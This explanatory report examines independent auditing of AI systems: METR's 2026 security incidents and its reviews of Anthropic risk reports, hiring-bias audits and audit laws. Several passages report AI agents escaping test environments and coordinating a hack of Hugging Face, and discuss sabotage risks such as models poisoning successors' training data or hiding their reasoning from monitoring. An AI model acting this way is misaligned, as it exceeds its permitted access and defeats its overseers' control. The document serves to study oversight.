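Even an honest evaluator can fail to protect a developer's secrets. METR's unusually detailed account of its two incidents in 2026 supports developers' concern about auditors' security.

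In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the AI-written software silently switched off its login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and got an agent's access key by asking for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use a lot of computing and produce many error messages, and the key had no spending limit.

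In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff. During the same period, METR accidentally published a database tool with a bug that exposed unpublished results. The database was supposed to cover only public models, but it mistakenly included some data from sensitive ones. The hackers tried the tool in passing, and METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. An independent security researcher found it, reported it privately and received a reward.

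METR already took stricter precautions than most universities could manage. In February it described giving unreleased models animal codenames, showing their outputs only to the people testing them, and restricting most services to approved devices. These precautions limited the damage in March because the researcher whose server was attacked had no access to sensitive models. After the incidents, METR hired a security lead, added spending alerts where it could, and separated its public website tools from its internal systems.

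### Matching the measure to the concern

| Concern | Measure that helps | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Remote execution or a secure enclave, so that no copy leaves the company's control | Flaws in the software |
| Copying through queries | A query cap, higher for identified researchers who agree not to train a model on the replies | A low cap prevents tests for rare failures |
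| Customers' privacy | Vetted researchers, supervised analysis and results that cover groups of people | Small groups can still identify someone |
| Misuse under cover of research | Vetting by a university or nonprofit, traceable keys and delayed publication of dangerous details | A skilled impostor may pass the vetting |
| Auditors' weak security | Separate storage for sensitive material, outside security tests, short-lived keys and spending alerts | One careless employee can bypass the rules |

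A company that cites one of these concerns should be willing to accept the measure that addresses it. In the hiring study, the researcher needs no weights or customer data, invents every applicant, and asks for nothing dangerous. The firm's one serious concern is copying, which it could address by supplying rounded scores and forbidding the researcher to build a rival model. It would have no security reason to stop the researcher from publishing the gap between men's and women's scores.

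## Evaluators inside AI companies: what they saw and what they could publish

Researchers whom an AI company invites inside can ask awkward questions without risking a ban or a lawsuit, but they sign an agreement that usually lets the company cut material from what they publish. METR has worked under several of these agreements and has disclosed enough of their terms to compare three engagements.

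METR's website lists five reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, dated October 2025 to November 2026. In August 2026, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation of an incident at OpenAI. From August to October 2026, METR also measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

| | Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Investigation at OpenAI | Assessment of research speed at Anthropic |
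|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A small METR team | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | The equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR staff |
| Duration | About nine weeks for the May 2026 review | Six days on site | Eleven weeks |
| Access | Unredacted reports, usually with internal documents and answers to questions | More than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, and staff who answered questions | Internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use; about 15 interviews |
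| Scope | Whether Anthropic's argument supports its conclusion | Seven agreed questions | How much faster Anthropic is improving its models, and how much of that is due to AI |
| Payment | None, under METR's usual policy | None | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Company's rights over the text | Redaction, plus a veto over publication for at least two reviews | Redaction of anything non-public except the scope and terms | Redaction of anything non-public |
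| Published result | Broad agreement that risk was low, with one finding that the evidence was inadequate | Preliminary answers to the seven questions | The main conclusions, without most of the strongest evidence |

### How METR tests a company's argument

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and a reviewer checks whether the argument holds. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also gave three general reasons for confidence: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably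 hide its reasoning during them, and it probably had no stable dangerous goals.

METR sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions the argument seemed to depend on, then asked for more detail, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It also read the unredacted report and a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team. It then graded each of the claims on the clarity of the evidence and the quality of the reasoning, and stated separately whether it agreed.

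METR graded claims separately from the arguments for them, so it could accept a claim and still mark down the argument. For example, it mostly agreed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but objected that a model might do simple harmful reasoning without writing any of it down. This objection slightly lowered METR's confidence, but METR still accepted that the risk was low.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. The report benefited, but the public never saw many of the faults METR had found.

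### The survey of 16 employees

METR was much more critical of a later report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of such abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

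In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey:

- **Coarse answers.** The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had believed the chance was 40%, they would have ticked the same box as people who thought it was 1%.
- **Leading wording.** The survey told employees that it was one of the company's main inputs for ruling the danger in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".
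- **One-sided follow-up.** Five people at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic sent messages to clarify the answers that implied more risk, which could have nudged people towards lower ones. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to suspect strong pressure.
- **A miscount.** One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

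METR also doubted that people judge AI's effect on their own work accurately, because it had found otherwise in earlier experiments. It objected to the reasoning too, because progress might still speed up dangerously without full automation if AI ran experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the direction of research.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate to show that the risk was very low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence.

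A reviewer of an unreleased model couldn't rely on months of public use as evidence. By the time of the review, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact the May review or block its publication. It did neither, which is good evidence that it was willing to accept criticism. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if none appeared. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under similar terms and also reported no redactions. But the reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". A company has less need to redact a review based on little more than its own argument.

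### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported what they had learned at OpenAI's offices. The company gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work, and unusually high usage limits on its models so that they could analyse the transcripts quickly.

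Their seven questions concerned how the agents had behaved, mostly during a single week. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. Readers could therefore learn a lot about the agents but not whether OpenAI had responded properly, which an auditor of the company would want to know. Six days is also far less than the weeks or months allowed at even the lowest AI Assurance Level, though those levels apply to a whole company.

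OpenAI staff collected the data the investigators requested, while the company's own inquiry was still going on. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's separate report before it came out and didn't check its claims.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. They also disclosed that they had changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. A notice about redactions doesn't cover such edits, and a change of emphasis can affect readers' conclusions as much as a missing number can. Publishing the company's comments alongside the report would let readers judge them.

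Even so, the investigators published a great deal of evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), one of them told careful readers of the report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine." The report included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' code or prompts, so another researcher could follow the reasoning but couldn't repeat the analysis exactly.

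### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR employees, who received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic kept the right to redact sensitive findings but gave up its veto over publication.

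METR published its assessment of research speed three weeks later, but did most of the work before the announcement. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The assessment is therefore a poor test of what evaluators could do with a full engagement on the new terms.

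METR estimated that, on tasks with clear instructions and answers, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

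METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

METR's access to private documents also let it check how Anthropic had described its own progress. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in a public report that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

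The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly caused by AI, as a threshold. With an uncertainty as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2.03, so Anthropic's public wording could have been accurate and still made readers too confident that the company was below the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

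### What the redaction notice tells readers

Anthropic alone could decide which non-public information to remove from METR's assessment. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. It did both at the start of the assessment, explaining that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

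The assessment also includes a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing evidence as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

METR had already used such a notice in May, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. There, METR told readers that it had described every important redaction. Without a notice, readers of the November assessment might have assumed that METR had published all its evidence, and wondered why it was so confident.

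Readers can't tell from a notice like this whether the missing evidence was favorable. Suppose an auditor runs ten tests on the hiring model, and it fails seven. If the firm has five of the failures redacted as confidential, the public sees three passes and two failures. These results are accurate, but they make the model look better than the full set would. A notice that half the results are missing would make readers cautious, but they would also need to know that all the missing results were failures. In METR's case, the evaluators could at least state their overall conclusion from everything they saw. They also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

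METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It said that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and the question remains open. That check might have tested Anthropic's commitment to safety more directly than anything else in the assessment.

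### Whether Anthropic should have the last word

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial, but it also concerns safety. If AI progress is getting dangerously fast, publishing a method that speeds up research could make the problem worse. Anthropic also argues that some information could help malicious actors, and that sharing it with evaluators lets the public hear reasoned conclusions that the company couldn't support in public.

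METR has accepted similar reasons before. In 2025, Anthropic asked it to assess the redactions in the company's own sabotage report. METR considered what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions reasonable on balance. When it recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing material, the company added some detail to the public report.

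In November, the redactions applied to METR's own report, and the company being assessed had the final say over them. Brinsa complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz also regrets the redactions but accepts METR's main conclusions.

Cotra's September essay gives a more basic reason to publish evidence. The science of measuring whether humans could lose control of AI is so young that evaluators have to make difficult judgement calls, which other scientists should be able to check. Readers may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should rarely have to trust its interpretation. Publishing evidence also exposes careless or overly friendly evaluators. After the November redactions, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

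Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, also wants companies to learn from each other's evidence. That conflicts with Anthropic's position only for some kinds of information. Rivals should be able to copy a better way of monitoring agents, because everyone is safer if they do. A company has a stronger case for keeping secret how it trains better models faster. An assessment of research speed depends heavily on those details, so it was always likely to have to leave out more evidence than a study of monitoring would.

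The argument for accepting imperfect terms is that evaluators inside companies have found things outsiders could hardly have found. In early 2026, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. Wijk and colleagues called their own investigation "an excellent precedent" and considered it very valuable for companies to involve independent researchers early.

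Evaluators have an interest in praising access that they hope to get again. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR takes no payment, but it uses free access and model credits from AI companies for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. The May review shows that it can criticise a company despite this. The November result is weaker evidence of independence, because a finding that AI is doubling a company's pace warns the public but also appeals to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time.

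The critics are right that the company controls the terms. METR's conclusion still has value, because a careful judgement by people who have seen the private evidence is better than the company's word alone. But the precedent could also make bad terms normal. If other developers copy both the access and the unlimited redaction right, evaluators may learn more each year while the public can check less of what they learn.

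### What readers can check, and terms that would help

Readers can check some parts of the November assessment much better than others. The estimate of 1.9 comes with an interval, several alternative calculations and a result that includes other companies' models. Outsiders could also look for a similar acceleration in public benchmark scores. Readers must mostly rely on METR's judgement for the claim that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. They can examine even less of the evidence on bottlenecks, although Lorica and Mowshowitz both highlight METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop research from accelerating further.

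Cotra hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, but concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. An informed reader could therefore use the published evidence to challenge the company's account, but not to test whether METR had weighed the redacted evidence correctly. As a METR employee, Cotra also had more reason than most people to trust METR.

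Some changes to the terms would be only a small burden on a company. Evaluators could replace a secret number with a range, so that a reader would know, for example, that algorithmic progress was twofold to fourfold a year without learning how Anthropic achieved it. The terms could guarantee evaluators the right to say whether the redacted evidence made their conclusion stronger or weaker. They could also require the company to give a reason for each redaction, which an outsider could assess using the four criteria METR applied in 2025.

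Redactions could expire too. Evidence about training methods from 2026 will probably be much less useful to rivals in 2028, but readers could still use it to check whether METR's judgement had been sound. When METR publishes the redacted version, it could also publish a fingerprint of the full text, as auditors do for software in a secure enclave, so that nobody could alter the text unnoticed before its release. Information that would help someone build a weapon should stay secret for longer.

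A second evaluator could examine the same private evidence and record its conclusion before seeing the first one's. Agreement between them would be much stronger evidence than one evaluator's assurance, and in their letter the evaluators already ask companies to admit more than one organisation. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to Hugging Face, but SecureBio specialises in biology and Accenture sells services built on Claude. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A second team given the same data could repeat METR's benchmark calculation in full, and might reach a different view of how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

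## Audit laws and public exposure: whether findings change conduct

Even an unredacted report changes nothing until someone acts on it. In the hiring example, the finding has to reach someone who can make the employer move the cut-off or the software firm repair the model. Someone then has to measure the rates again, because an announced repair may not work.

Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot ended because the official who received the results had the power to stop it. Outside auditors can't stop a system themselves, so they depend on bad publicity, a legal duty, or customers and insurers who don't want to pay for a faulty product.

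### Gender Shades

The best-known case of publicity changing companies' conduct is *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They had only black-box access, the same as any developer who bought the service.

Existing collections of test photographs were mostly of light-skinned men, so a system could score well on average and still do badly on everyone else. The researchers built their own collection from portraits of members of parliament. About 45% were women, and 46% had darker skin by a scale that dermatologists use. They calculated the error rate for each combination of gender and skin type. The rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

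They released the results using a practice from computer security, where researchers warn a company about a flaw before telling the public. In December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper without any company names. The *New York Times* reported the results, with the names, in February 2018.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos:

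| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst groups, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
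| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

IBM released a new version 66 days after the private warning, and the other two companies took just over six months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 18 to 30 percentage points.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start. The sample of five companies is also very small. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so the audit likely prompted at least some of the work. Naming several rivals at once probably helped, because none of them wanted to be the last to fix the problem.

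The second test also showed that IBM had overstated its improvement. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the photographs on which its software was at least 99% confident, which left out many of the mistakes.

Even a real fix may cover only the task that was audited. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that some wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A fix can also cause new harm. To make its systems work on a wider range of people, IBM built a face recognition dataset from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

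In June 2020, during the protests against police racism in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market and Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law governing it. Campaigners and members of Congress had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years, but the protests were the more immediate cause. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's gender.

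The error rates describe products that the companies replaced long ago. Auditors can still use the method, though it suits some systems better than others. It suited the face services because anyone could buy them, the right answers were easy to establish, and more varied training photographs did much to fix the fault. It is harder to apply to the hiring firm, which sells only to employers, and a low score for a woman isn't visibly wrong the way calling her a man is.

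### What New York City requires

New York City tried to require public disclosure of audit findings. Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced from July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision about hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions that people reached in other ways. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

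*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The duty falls on employers, but most of them rent their software from another company, so their auditor usually can't examine the model's code or training data.

For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median (the middle score of everyone in the sample). Suppose 260 of the 500 men and 240 of the 500 women who applied scored above it. Their rates are 52% and 48%, so the employer publishes a ratio of 0.92. But the employer invites only people who score above 70, and 200 men and 150 women do. The ratio for invitations, the decision that matters to applicants, is 0.75, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

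### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as if they were looking for a job, and spent up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had posted both. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the rates might be different for other jobs, such as warehouse work.

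The students found nothing for about 95% of employers, and nobody outside the companies can tell how many of those broke the law. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and not published the result. It might have emailed notices to applicants, or posted everything where the students didn't find it.

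Of the 267 employers in the study that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish could be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used a covered tool, to 100%, if only those 14 did. The law lets each employer decide whether its tool is covered, and two employers can use the same model and reach opposite answers because one says its recruiters give more weight to the interview. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York. That isn't necessarily better for applicants, since no law requires an audit of the human recruiters who replace the software.

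An employer also has a reason to hide a bad result. The law's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs much more. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The 13 different reports in *Null Compliance* contained 386 ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The same auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Their recollections aren't a representative sample, but selective publication would explain the contrast.

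Legislators could protect employers from being sued over audits they publish, though applicants would lose a remedy. A better solution is to require employers to file every audit with the city, so the city could see which employers had stopped publishing.

### Auditing the audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no public collection, and some employers had replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year.

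In this larger set, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough for the audit to be counted. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

Missing data makes many of the better results unreliable too. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing, a group's true selection rate lies between

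selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x).

In the hiring example, suppose another 100 applicants had left the gender question blank. If all of them were women the employer rejected, the women's rate would be 150 / 600, or 25%, and the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.63. If all of them were women it invited, the ratio would rise to 1.04. Using this kind of assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

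Some audits had little connection to real hiring. When there isn't enough real data, the law allows invented "test data", and in at least one case the auditor used scores from a random number generator. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so an employer might post an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when it lacked data on most applicants, and the researchers never saw it fail one.

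Diakopoulos argues that the harder an audit's quality is to attack, the less a company can dispute the audit's implications. By that standard, a critic who used one of these reports against an employer would be in a weak position.

### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. Few applicants are likely to complain, since they can't tell whether a tool scored them or whether the law covers it. The law also gives them no right to sue.

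In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't followed its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

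The comptroller's review had more visible results than most of the bias audits. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. These are good signs, but a law firm that defends companies against investigations has some interest in making enforcement sound imminent. The Center for Democracy and Technology judged in September 2026 that the law seemed too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

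### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. The EU publishes a list of these companies, so a missing audit is easy to notice. This solves a problem with New York's law, under which a company with no published audit may have broken the law or may not be covered by it.

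The Act also turns several of the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter into law. The auditor can't sell the platform other services on the same matters in the year before or after the audit, and can't take a fee that depends on the result. The platform must let the auditor see its data and premises, but it still chooses the auditor, which the researchers in Gujarat had prevented. Hartmann and colleagues count auditors under contract to a company as second-party, and cite the worry that large companies could use their market power to capture them.

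The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The platform then publishes both the audit and its response, though it can remove confidential information. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

The first reports came out in late 2024 and gave a separate conclusion for each legal duty. This is more useful than one overall grade because the next auditor can check whether the platform has fixed a particular failure. But the audits' effect is hard to separate from that of the European Commission's investigations. For instance, the Commission fined X €120 million in a case it opened in December 2023. It had announced its preliminary findings by July 2024, months before the first audits were public, so the published audits can't have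 prompted the case.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act lets the developers of hiring tools and most other high-risk systems do their own assessments. Hartmann and colleagues cite critics who ask who will audit the internal auditors.

National authorities can inspect afterwards by demanding a developer's documents and training data, and can get the source code if other ways of checking have failed. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In its *Digital Omnibus* proposal of November 2025, the Commission asked to postpone them to December 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

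General-purpose models face a stronger regulator, the Commission. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to the same limits, as The Next Web reported that month. The Act also lets it appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or to its source code. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, a much stronger deterrent than New York's $1,500 a day.

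The first test may come soon. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission might be able to inspect the finished models but not the experiments in which these incidents happened.

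### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. An auditor who shows that a developer skipped a promised test has found a possible breach of the law. But companies write their own frameworks, so the threat of penalties could encourage them to promise less.

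New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Of the frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois, only the Illinois law makes developers hire an outside auditor, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). When the firm wrote in June 2026, it expected the governor to sign the Illinois law soon. A bill of 29 July in the New York State Assembly (2026) would have third parties unaffiliated with the developer verify compliance with the state's rules.

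Other states are considering "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would certify AI systems. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), the original version of California's SB 813 would have given companies some protection from lawsuits if they chose to be certified in an area such as children's safety. The bill stalled in 2025. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the sponsors of SB 813 and a separate bill, AB 1405, announced in June that they were amending the two to work together on standards for outside assessments. Virginia chose to study the idea first, and its General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a report by 1 November 2026 on whether such a system would work, what it would cost and whether the state could license the organisations.

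### Proposals for a federal law

In June 2026, members of the House of Representatives released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would license independent verification organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). The sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports the bill. The federal attorney general, and in some circumstances state attorneys general, could seek civil penalties. The draft would also protect whistleblowers. Its main duties for developers would expire after three years, which would make Congress reconsider them but would also let companies wait for them to lapse.

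Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 22 July, would set up federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, and its full title includes "Independent Evaluation". MeriTalk reports that a more modest bill, the VET AI Act, would have NIST write detailed guidelines for outside evaluators. These could help evaluators agree on methods, but they wouldn't require any company to give evaluators access.

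These proposals differ most in what happens when an evaluator finds a model dangerous. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three of them. Under the Great American AI Act, an attorney general could ask a court to stop the company. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or deter deployment of a model that an outside assessment found too risky, while OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. Fathom promotes independent verification and backed SB 813, so it isn't a neutral judge of the idea's merits. The comparison is still useful because a company can release a model in a day, while a court order can take months.

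*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would let the government block risky training as well as release, and would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

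The power to block training could prevent harm inside a company before a model's release, and a waiting period would give evaluators more time. But an official with that power would need evidence held by the company, so the law would have to specify what evaluators can see and publish. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Expensive audits could have that effect, and exempting small developers would reduce it.

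### Customers and insurers

Buyers can act on an audit without a new law. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the frontier AI they buy, especially for health and defence. They also want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI from ordinary policies, because a company without cover would have a reason to get an audit that satisfies an insurer. The voluntary White House Accord includes a promise to hire outside auditors but no penalty for breaking it.

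Market pressure mainly protects the people who pay, and job applicants don't pay for the hiring model. Local Law 144 is based on the assumption that applicants can use audits to avoid biased employers. In *Null Compliance*, trained students often failed to find the documents after clicking through 17 or more pages, and none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants who need a job may also have little choice about where to apply.

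### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who audits | Access | Penalty | Effect on conduct so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
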